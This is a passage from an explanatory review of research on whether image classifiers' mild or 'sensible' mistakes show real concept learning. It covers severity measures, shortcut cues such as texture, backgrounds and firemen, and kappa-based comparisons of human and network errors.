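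Severity adds so little here because it closely tracks accuracy within each family. The appendix to *LCA-on-the-Line* shows that ImageNet accuracy accounts for 97% of the differences in severity among the vision models and 94% among the image-text models, but 17% across all 75 models. When accuracy on unfamiliar pictures is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, each family forms its own line, and the image-text models do better on unfamiliar pictures than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. Plotting against severity instead brings the two lines together.

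If accuracy were fitted with a separate line for each family of models, it would account for at least 82% of the differences on ImageNet-Sketch and 80% on ImageNet-R, slightly more than severity does with one line. Severity has the practical advantage that it can be used without knowing a model's family. As evidence about concepts, though, the striking figures largely reflect one contrast between two groups of models. Those groups differ in the kind and amount of their training data and in how they choose a label, as well as in whatever features they learned.

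Shi and colleagues favour the view that image-text models have learned features that transfer better. They also suspect that training on ImageNet inflates the vision models' accuracy on it. That would explain why accuracy is misleading when comparing the two families, but it wouldn't show whether either has learned the intended concepts. Image-text models may also make milder mistakes partly because they choose between label texts, and related classes have related names.

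Their own experiment shows that the wording of the labels affects accuracy. They kept CLIP's image encoder the same and changed the label texts from plain names to phrases that added broader categories, such as dog and animal for a dalmatian. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 43.1% on ObjectNet. When the phrases gave false categories, such as calling a dalmatian a kind of seabird, accuracy fell to 48.3% on ImageNet.

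The flaw that Karthik and colleagues found also matters for *LCA-on-the-Line*, which averages severity over mistakes only. Multiplying each network's severity by its error rate gives the average over all images, which is 1.75 bits for ResNet-50 and 2.66 for the CLIP model. ResNet-50 does better on this average, which would again give the wrong forecast for unfamiliar pictures.

This does not prove that the milder average is an illusion, and looking only at a model's mistakes is reasonable for someone who wants to know what they are like. But the CLIP model made 15.4 more mistakes per hundred images than ResNet-50. If it had made all of ResNet-50's mistakes at the same distances, and its additional mistakes averaged 6.0 bits, its average severity would be exactly what Shi and colleagues measured. Six bits is about the distance from an ostrich to a crane, since the smallest category that contains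 both is birds, with 59 classes. The figures could therefore be the same even if CLIP's mistake was no milder than ResNet-50's on any picture that both got wrong. Comparing the two models on just those pictures would show whether CLIP's mistakes were milder there.

The lowest category that an ostrich and a lion share is "vertebrate", which puts them 8.4 bits apart, the same distance as a snake and a dog. *LCA-on-the-Line* therefore scores the usual example of a sensible mistake the same as the mistake that should expose a grass detector. Its measure rewards much closer mistakes, such as confusing one bird with another or one snake with another. A model that often confuses very different animals gets little credit, even if it never mistakes an animal for something else.

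### Trees made from a network's own features

WordNet covers only some datasets, so Shi and colleagues also built trees without it. They averaged a trained network's features over the pictures of each class, then sorted the 1,000 averages into 2 clusters, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 512. Two classes count as close if they share a small cluster. They built a tree from each of the 75 models and used each tree to score the mistakes of all 75.

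They describe the clustered trees' results as similar to WordNet's, which is fair for ObjectNet. Squaring the clustered trees' average correlation there gives an R² of about 0.86, against 0.92 for WordNet. WordNet's figures are clearly higher on three other datasets, with 0.82 against 0.60 on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.78 against 0.51 on ImageNet-R and 0.70 against 0.44 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-v2 the clustered trees do better, with 0.66 against WordNet's 0.34.

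A clustered tree groups classes that a network's features place close together, whether their pictures share necks, lawns or anything else. It uses no definitions, yet it predicts accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well as a tree built from a dictionary, so a severity score can evidently be useful without referring to meaning. This result fits the look-alike reading, on which near misses come from shared appearance and surroundings.

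WordNet's lead on the drawings and renditions might indicate that meanings add information that appearance in photographs lacks. It might also reflect how crude the clustered trees are. They have only ten levels, and the team clustered each level separately, so two classes can share a small cluster but fall into different large ones.

Trees based on meaning and trees based on looks have a good deal in common. Alsallakh and colleagues, whose confusion matrices showed WordNet's groups, cite earlier work that concluded that visual categories are naturally hierarchical. Where looks and meanings agree this closely, neither tree can show whether a network's near misses come from similar looks or similar meanings.

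Bertinetto and colleagues came closer to separating closeness on the tree from visual similarity. They took a biological tree of 1,010 classes, moved the classes to random places on it, and trained networks to make mistakes that were near on the shuffled tree. The networks largely failed at this, and did far worse than on the real tree, where related classes tend to look alike. This is what one would expect if networks learn which classes are close on the tree from how they look. It also means that a designer cannot expect a network to confuse two classes more often just because the tree places them together.

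### Training the last layer on the tree

All the evidence from the 75 models is correlational, but Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the training. They kept the features of six networks fixed and retrained only the last layer, which turns features into scores for the labels. They trained one version of the layer on the ordinary labels and another on a mixture of ordinary labels and soft labels derived from WordNet, with most of the weight on the soft labels. The final classifier blended the parameters of the two layers.

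All six networks improved on drawings, renditions, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and none lost accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-50 gained the most, rising from 36.5% to 42.5% on ImageNet-R and from 10.3% to 16.2% on ImageNet-A. The other five gained between one and two points on ImageNet-R and often less than that on ObjectNet.

Some of this gain has little to do with the tree. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, blending layers without any soft labels raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.9% to 32.7%. Adding the WordNet labels raised it to 33.8%, or to 35.1% with settings that lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. With the same settings, accuracy on ImageNet-R was only 32.4% when the soft labels came from a tree built from ResNet-18's own features, and 33.7% when the tree came from an image-text model. The choice of tree evidently matters, so using less extreme labels does not fully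 explain the gain. Shi and colleagues did not test a shuffled tree here, which would have been a cleaner comparison. They also report accuracy after this training but not severity, so the experiment does not show that the improved classifiers made milder mistakes.

Training on soft labels can create a mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which accuracy scores alone do not measure. Karthik and colleagues compared how confident networks were with how often they were right. On the 608-class set, the average gap was 1.6 percentage points for an ordinary network and 57 for one trained entirely on very soft labels (β = 4). A large gap is expected, since such labels train the network to spread its probability widely, but it was still 11 points after a standard correction. Such a network may rank its guesses sensibly while giving a poor indication of when to trust them.

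In *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, a set of reading notes from work on a biological image model, Stevens concludes that vision models learn hierarchies naturally and that hierarchical objectives "never outperform regular objectives". Bertinetto and colleagues' results mostly support this on ordinary test images, where their soft labels often lowered accuracy and at best left it about the same. Stevens invites readers to dispute the conclusion, and the gains that Shi and colleagues report on unfamiliar pictures are an exception to it.

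These results are better evidence than the correlations are that a hierarchy contains information a classifier can use. They are weaker evidence that training on the hierarchy teaches a network what an ostrich is, because only the last layer was trained. The features that helped with the drawings must already have been in the network, and the soft labels changed only how much each feature counted.

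## Networks known to use the wrong cue

Shi and colleagues had to guess which features their 75 models relied on. Mistakes are easier to interpret when we already know which cue a network uses, and several teams have built or found networks that rely on something other than the intended concept. If these networks' mistakes are as sensible as other networks' mistakes, then sensible mistakes are weak evidence that a network has learned the intended concept.

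### Adding up small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. The name comes from older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted small details in a picture and ignored their positions.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each feature depends on only a small patch of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 stacks many filters that cover three by three pixels, so its upper layers can combine information from across the whole image. Brendel and Bethge shrank most of these filters to a single pixel, which limits each feature to a square patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version. The full image is 224 pixels a side, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of it.

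The network works out how strongly each patch supports each label and then takes the average:

z_c = (1/P) Σ_p w_c · h(x_p)

Here x_p is one of the P patches, h(x_p) is a list of 2,048 numbers that describe it, and w_c is the set of weights for class c. The average z_c is the raw score that goes into the softmax. An average doesn't depend on order, so rearranging the patches wouldn't change the score. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

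The table shows how often the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The last column gives the correlation between the BagNet's raw scores and those of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network. The accuracies for 9-pixel patches and for ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

| Patch size | Right label in top five | Correlation with VGG-16 |
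|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 87.6% | 0.88 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.9% | – |

With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet matches AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can evidently reach that accuracy without representing how a dog's parts fit together.

In the limited comparisons available, BagNets also resemble ordinary networks in their errors. The raw scores of the larger BagNet and VGG-16 have a correlation of 0.88. These scores cover the wrong labels as well as the right one, so the correlation suggests that the two networks largely agree on which wrong labels come close. Brendel and Bethge also found that accuracy on each class was "fairly consistent" between BagNet-33 and ordinary networks, so mostly the same classes were hard for both. They did not measure how often two networks gave the same wrong label or how severe the mistakes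 were, which would have been the most direct test.

A masking experiment gives firmer evidence that ordinary networks depend on the same details as BagNets. Brendel and Bethge used BagNets to pick the most informative small squares in each picture, blanked out 100 of them (about an eighth of the picture), and tested ordinary networks on the masked pictures. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading answer fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. Four standard methods for finding the important parts of a picture lowered it only to 0.38 at best, even though they had access to ResNet-50 itself.

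Because each image patch contributes separately to a BagNet's answer, anyone can look up which patches produced it. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and so tend to confuse them with storks and other birds. Under the concept reading, such confusions count in a network's favour. A beak is part of what makes a bird a bird, so the network may have learned a fragment of the concept. The tench, a large fish, is a clearer case of a wrong cue. BagNets often recognise it by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A network that relies on fingers would presumably confuse the tench with other fish that people hold up, and those mistakes would look sensible too.

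Some mistakes that BagNet-33 and VGG-16 share look odd. For example, both labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because the cut edges of a green cucumber in the picture look like those of an apple.

VGG-16 resembles a BagNet most closely. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures to destroy the overall shapes but keep the local patterns, its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combine distant parts of a picture more than VGG-16 does, so a BagNet is a less accurate guide to how they work.

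### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combine the shape of one category with the surface texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, for example to give the outline of a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks had classified the original photographs correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category.

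Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. All four networks chose the texture more often, with AlexNet choosing the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

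The network called the cat an elephant because it was responding to the elephant skin texture in the image. Cats and elephants are both mammals, so this is a milder mistake on the WordNet tree than calling a snake a dog. Someone who saw only the two labels could take it as a sign that the network has a rough idea of what a cat is.

The design of these networks doesn't force them to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left most shapes recognisable but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also put the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, without having trained on any. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five score of only 10.0% on the repainted pictures, even after training on them, against 70.0%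 on the ordinary ones. The preference for texture therefore seems to come largely from training on photographs that can be labelled from small details alone.

Later researchers have questioned whether the cue is really texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also covers the background with the texture, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first objection. Removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

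In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. The answer matched neither cue in about three quarters of the images. People also had trouble with the textures and often disagreed about what they showed.

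Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, which avoided putting cues in conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, which suggests that it doesn't rely mainly on texture. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the smaller parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape. This fits the BagNet results fairly well, since the small loss from the 3-by-3 shuffle suggests that ResNet-50 depends little on the arrangement of a whole animal.

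Newer networks depend less on local detail. ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy in the 6-by-6 test when trained with an up-to-date procedure, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Models trained on images and text together came closest to people. Several small convolutional networks, however, remained very sensitive to the finer shuffle. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still relied more on texture than on shape when tested on small cue-conflict pictures, and that using language during training moved them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule that imitates how human sight develops as another way to achieve shape-based vision.

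In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for the effect of texture in unaltered photographs. They gave a network pictures of pure texture and recorded which objects it named. They then assigned each photograph the texture that produced the most similar answers. In ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, over 90% of the photographs were assigned a texture other than the one the network associated most strongly with the correct label.

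Hoak and colleagues take this as strong evidence that misleading textures cause the mistakes, but the argument is partly circular because their method identifies the texture from the network's output. If the network mislabels a photograph as a honeycomb, the method will tend to report a honeycomb-like texture whatever caused the mistake. The method does detect real textures to some extent, since ten graduate students choosing among four textures agreed with it on 61% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 25% for guessing. For several snakes, though, the students chose "swirly", describing the coiled body, while the method reported "flecked", describing the scales.

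### Why a wrong cue gives sensible answers

The look-alike reading requires that related things tend to look alike and appear in similar places. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, found this tendency even with a measure of similarity that involves no learning. They measured the visual distance between ImageNet categories using GIST, a fixed formula that records which way the edges run in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, and compared it with the distance between the categories in WordNet.

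On average, visual distance rose steadily with distance in meaning. A comparison based only on colours showed a similar trend. A program that picked the category with the most similar pictures should therefore make milder mistakes than random guessing, even though it would have no concept of anything.

Deselaers and Ferrari also repeated the comparison with the objects cropped out of their photographs, which shows what the backgrounds contribute:

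- Dogs and horses often appear against similar scenery. For closely related categories like these, whole photographs understated how different the animals looked.
- Beyond a certain distance in meaning, cropped objects were all about equally different from one another. Whole photographs continued to grow more different, because animals and man-made objects appear in very different places.

Scenery alone could often keep a network from mistaking an animal for an artifact, which would help explain the two large blocks in the confusion matrix, one for natural objects and one for artifacts. However, GIST may exaggerate the role of the background, because it is meant to describe whole scenes and neural networks don't compare pictures the way it does.

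Some evidence suggests, however, that networks' confusions can follow meaning more closely than appearance. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) ranked pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by similarity in meaning, by similarity in appearance, and by how often five trained networks confused them. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.39 between confusions and meaning but only 0.21 between confusions and appearance.

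The networks' mistakes appear to follow meaning more than looks, but the measures of appearance were crude and hardly agreed with one another. One was the average difference between corresponding pixels, which misses visual features that a network can detect, such as fur or a snout. The correlation with meaning is also less impressive than it seems, because the rankings included each class paired with itself. A baseline that encoded only each class's match with itself reached a correlation of 0.21.

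In CIFAR-100, the largest mismatches between how similar two classes look and how close they are in meaning all paired "forest" with an animal that people usually photograph against similar scenery. The class tree places forests far from forest animals, so confusing the two counts as a severe mistake, but confusing two forest animals because of the same scenery counts as a mild one.

Filus and colleagues found links between classes in the final-layer weights of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. In one network, the weights for coral reef were close to those for rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs. In another, the weights for toucan were close to those for green mamba, possibly because both have green markings, and the weights for robin were close to those for "stage", possibly because some musical instruments look like branches. The researchers based these explanations on a few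 pictures and did not test them by altering the pictures.

Such odd pairs were exceptions. Most of the strongest links joined classes that share a fairly specific category in WordNet. The same was true of DINOv2. Because DINOv2 learned from images alone, without labels or text, this result favours the look-alike reading.

### The leopard-print sofa

A network that uses the wrong cue usually still gives sensible answers, so it may take an unusual picture to expose the cue. *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015) began with a network that had recognised a leopard with high confidence, with "jaguar" and "cheetah" as its distant second and third choices. The coats alone are enough to separate the three cats, so this ranking doesn't show that the network had learned anything else about them. Jaguars have large rosettes with a small spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes,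 and cheetahs have plain spots. A network that had learned only the spots could classify most photographs of these cats correctly, and would probably confuse them only with one another.

Khurshudov then gave a similar network, CaffeNet, a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, and the network classified it as a big cat. Commercial image-recognition services also failed, at least one of them on a copy turned on its side.

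The likelihood ratio shows why the sofa is so informative. A network that knows what cats look like might call a leopard a jaguar about as often as a network that knows only spots, so that mistake has a ratio near 1. But the first network should almost never call the sofa a jaguar, while the second would nearly every time. This mistake is about as severe as possible on the WordNet tree, and it is also much better evidence about the network's cue than even many confusions among cats.

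The sofa shows that spots were enough without jaws and paws, but one example doesn't prove that the network ignored those features in photographs of real leopards. According to Khurshudov, ordinary tests miss the problem because leopard-print sofas are rare, both in life and in ImageNet.

### Birds on the wrong background

Instead of waiting for a lucky find, researchers can plant a shortcut on purpose and collect pictures that contradict it. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, use in their experiments. Its makers sorted bird species into landbirds and waterbirds, then mostly paired landbirds with land backgrounds and waterbirds with water. A minority of the pictures have the opposite background, which gives four groups:

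| Group | Answer of a model that uses the bird | Answer of a model that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | landbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | landbird | waterbird (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | waterbird | landbird (wrong) |

A model that classifies pictures by background alone makes no mistakes on a test set where every background matches its object, however many pictures the set contains. If 5% of the pictures have mismatched backgrounds, the model still scores 95%, which looks good, but all of its mistakes are on those pictures.

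As with the wolves and huskies, there are only two labels, so every mistake is equally plausible and equally severe. Rating the errors by severity or plausibility therefore couldn't distinguish a model that relies on the background from one that sometimes misjudges an unclear bird. The shortcut shows only in which pictures the model gets wrong, and someone has to sort the errors by background to notice it.

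Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP averaged 84.2% accuracy but scored only 35.2% in its worst group. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something was biasing CLIP towards the wrong answer in that group. The background is the likely cause, although a general preference for one of the two labels could also lower a single group's score. Scores for all four groups would show which it was.

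Păduraru and colleagues also removed every mismatched picture from the training data and trained a final layer on CLIP's features. In the remaining pictures, the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. On a test set that included mismatches, the classifier's accuracy averaged 72.7% and was 43.2% in its worst group.

The most famous example of a network using the wrong cue is probably a legend. In the story, an army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree on nearly every detail, including whose tanks they were and which pictures were sunny. The likely source is a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-finding network had learned only to separate bright pictures from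 dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and tuned a CLIP image model to separate them. The model classified all its training photographs correctly. They then tested it on new photographs in which tanks and brightness went together less often. Among the photographs the model ranked as most tank-like, more lacked a tank than contained one.

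Leask and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on brightness. That is very likely, given how they chose the photographs, but they report no accuracy figures and no test that changed only the brightness. CLIP apparently made this mistake despite its broad earlier training, which partly answers the argument in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that a modern network is unlikely to make it. That argument is based on such networks usually starting from broad earlier training and often training on randomly brightened copies of each picture.

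The same history of the legend describes a real case in which Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognise them. It was surprisingly accurate, and its labels could never look absurd because they were all insects. The team discovered the problem from a map of which parts of the picture had affected the answers.

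### Looking for shortcuts in the errors

Nobody knows in advance which backgrounds matter for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some researchers have tried to find shortcuts automatically from a model's errors. One such method, B2T, captions images and looks for words that are unusually common in the captions of misclassified images. On Waterbirds it found "forest", "woods" and "branch" for landbirds, and "ocean", "beach" and "boat" for waterbirds. When Păduraru and colleagues added these words to CLIP's label texts, accuracy in the worst group rose from 35.2% to 48.1%, which suggests that the words described some of what was misleading CLIP.

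The method works on Waterbirds because the dataset contains landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. As Păduraru and colleagues point out, ordinary test sets rarely contain the pictures that would contradict a shortcut, and without them the shortcut causes no errors to analyse. Searching the training data for objects that often appear with a label avoids this problem, but it cannot show which of those associations the model learned.

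Their own method, BEE, examines the weights of the trained classifier instead. It relies on the fact that CLIP represents pictures and words as lists of numbers that can be compared directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start the weights for each class at CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the weights on labelled pictures, which moves them away from that starting point.
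3. Collect words and phrases from captions of the training pictures, and discard those that name or describe one of the classes.
4. Check which of the remaining phrases the trained weights for each class now resemble.

For class k and phrase i, the score is

s = w_k · m_i − min_j (w_j · m_i)

Here w_k is the trained weights for the class, m_i is CLIP's representation of the phrase, and the second term is the lowest match between that phrase and any class. A high score means the phrase matches this class much better than at least one other class. For "fire truck", "firemen" was among the high-scoring phrases.

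To check the result, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and inspected them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none of the pictures showed one. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog cut accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and the classifier labelled 37.2% of the pictures with the added food "American lobster".

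Photos of firemen with peafowl are rare, so the ordinary validation set would probably never have exposed this cue. The errors became informative once the researchers suspected a particular shortcut and made pictures to test it.

Other networks also did worse on the peafowl pictures with firemen. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, and that of Swin-B, a vision transformer, fell to 81.5%. Some of this drop may reflect the difficulty of classifying a bird among several people, rather than any link to fire trucks. That explanation is unlikely for the original classifier, because it answered "fire truck" so often.

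BEE can find only shortcuts that appear in its list of phrases, examines only the classifier's last layer, and cannot show whether an association came from ImageNet or from CLIP's earlier training. Still, an experiment on Waterbirds suggests that the phrases it finds matter. Păduraru and colleagues again trained a classifier without any mismatched pictures, but this time penalised it for linking those phrases more closely to one label than to the other. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used randomly chosen unrelated phrases.

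## Whether people and networks fail on the same images

If a network recognises snakes much as people do, it should find roughly the same photographs difficult. Researchers can test this by comparing the network's mistakes with people's, without first guessing which cue the network relies on. To catch the classifier that mistook peafowl for fire trucks, by contrast, they first had to suspect that it relied on firemen. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure that most later work uses for this comparison.

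### Agreement beyond chance

Accuracy measures how many images a classifier gets wrong, but not which ones. Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 photographs and get 80 right. Failing on the same 20 photographs would suggest that they look for similar things, while failing on 20 different ones would suggest that they do not.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore mark each answer as right or wrong and count the images on which two observers (people or networks) receive the same mark. Some of this agreement is luck. If the observers have accuracies p_i and p_j and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

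c_exp = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. For two observers at 80%, this gives 0.64 + 0.04, so they would agree on 68% of the images by chance. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. If our two observers agree on 76% of the images, kappa is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25. They then fail together on 8 images in 100, compared with 4 if their errors were unrelated. Kappa would be 1 if they failed on the same 20 images, and −0.25 if they each failed on 20 but had no failures in common.

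Two observers can have a high kappa and still work in different ways, just as the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort return identical lists by different methods. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. On their account, a low kappa can be evidence that a network does not see as people do.

### Ten people, sixteen networks and a model of the brain

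The main data came from three experiments with ten people each. One used the 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, another used 160 line drawings made by an edge detector, and the third used 160 black silhouettes. In all three, people saw each image briefly and chose one of the same 16 everyday categories. For the cue-conflict images, only the shape's category counted as correct.

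Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to 16 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They reduced the networks' 1,000 possible labels to 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of all the classes in each category, for example all the dog breeds for "dog".

They also tested CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system. It is recurrent, so it processes its own output again before classifying the image. Its developers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that recognises objects. They based this on Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks largely on how well their internal activity predicts recordings from primate brains.

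These are the values of kappa for the cue-conflict images:

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

By this measure, CORnet-S, the model of the brain, behaved almost exactly like an ordinary network. The errors of any two people were more alike than those of CORnet-S and any person.

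Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero for the line drawings, but clearly higher for the silhouettes. In all three experiments, pairs of networks were more consistent with each other than pairs of people were. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although they have different numbers of layers (121 and 18) and connect them differently. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors only on the silhouettes.

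A fourth comparison, with only two human participants, used unaltered ImageNet photographs. The gap between people and networks also appeared there, although both were right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

### Which wrong label

Error consistency counts an image as an agreement when a person and a network both misclassify it, even if they choose different wrong labels. If a person calls a snake a dog and a network calls it a teapot, that counts the same as if both had said "dog". The measure therefore does not reflect how plausible each mistake looks.

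*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally accurate classifiers, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. The paper compares the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who fail the same question may just have found it difficult, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding, or the question is misleading.

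Their first measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong:

MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of those images on which the observers gave the same wrong label. The chance term p_e comes from how often each observer used each label. Suppose both observers label 50% of these images "dog", 30% "lizard" and 20% "teapot". They would match by chance on 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38% of the images. If they actually match on 69%, misclassification agreement is 0.31/0.62, or 0.5.

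The chance term does not depend on what the picture shows, so even a very coarse shared ability raises the score. In a test with five animal classes and five vehicle classes, all equally common among the joint errors, two observers might be able to tell animals from vehicles but otherwise guess at random among the four wrong labels on the correct side. Their answers would match 25% of the time, compared with the 10% the formula gives for chance, and they would score about 0.17. A modest score may therefore mean only that both observers recognised the broad group, which networks learn to do very early in training.

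Xu and colleagues' second measure, class-level error similarity, does not require the observers to have seen the same images. For each true class, it compares the two distributions of wrong labels using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum (1 bit) when they have no label in common. If a person's wrong answers for snakes are 80% "lizard" and 20% "dog", and a network's are the reverse, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. If the network says only "teapot", it is 1 bit. The measure adds up the classes and turns the total into a similarity:

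CLED = Σ_i w_i JSD(π_i^A, π_i^B)

CLES = 1 / (1 + CLED)

Here π_i^A and π_i^B are the two observers' distributions of wrong labels for class i, and the weight w_i grows with the number of errors they made on that class. Adding a small constant to every count keeps rare labels from having zero probability. The measure needs only confusion matrices, so researchers can apply it to old models whose individual answers nobody kept. But because the weights are counts, the score also depends on the number of errors, so comparisons are safest within one test set.

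Neither measure takes the meaning of the labels into account. If a person answers "lizard", a network that answers "dog" counts as disagreeing just as much as one that answers "teapot". LCA distance does depend on what the labels mean, but it doesn't use people's answers.

Xu and colleagues applied the measures to 14 sets of altered images for which human answers existed. On average, errors were most similar between two networks, less similar between two people, and least similar between a person and a network. These differences were small compared with the variation within each type of pair, so the order is only suggestive. Some pairs had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly distorted images. They failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers, as one would expect when the images themselves are hard to recognize.

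### Errors and internal activity

Xu and colleagues also asked whether networks that make similar errors process their inputs in similar ways. They compared all three error measures with centred kernel alignment, a measure of internal similarity based on whether images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in another. They used the altered images, ImageNet-A, and two collections of kitchen videos in which networks had to recognise activities.

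Within a dataset, pairs of networks with similar errors usually had similar internal activity, and the rank correlations were mostly strong. Comparing the networks' wrong labels sometimes helped reveal internal differences. For example, Inception differed internally from the other convolutional networks. This difference showed up in misclassification agreement, which compares wrong labels, but largely not in error consistency.

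All of these comparisons were between networks, because the researchers had no recordings of brain activity to match the human answers. Networks trained on the same photographs already have much in common, so similar errors could be good evidence of similar processing in two networks but poor evidence of it in a network and a person.

### How accuracy limits the score

Dividing by the possible agreement corrects kappa for luck, but kappa still depends on accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two observers with very different accuracies can never have a high kappa. A person who is right on 80% of the images and a network that is right on 20% must disagree on at least 60% of them, even if the same images are difficult for both.

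Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, work out the limit. If the accuracies differ by d, agreement is at most 1 − d, and agreement by chance is at least (1 − d²)/2. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For d = 0.6, the highest possible kappa is 0.12. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, the gap was about that large. The last column below gives the limit for an average person and an average network, calculated from the accuracies they list:

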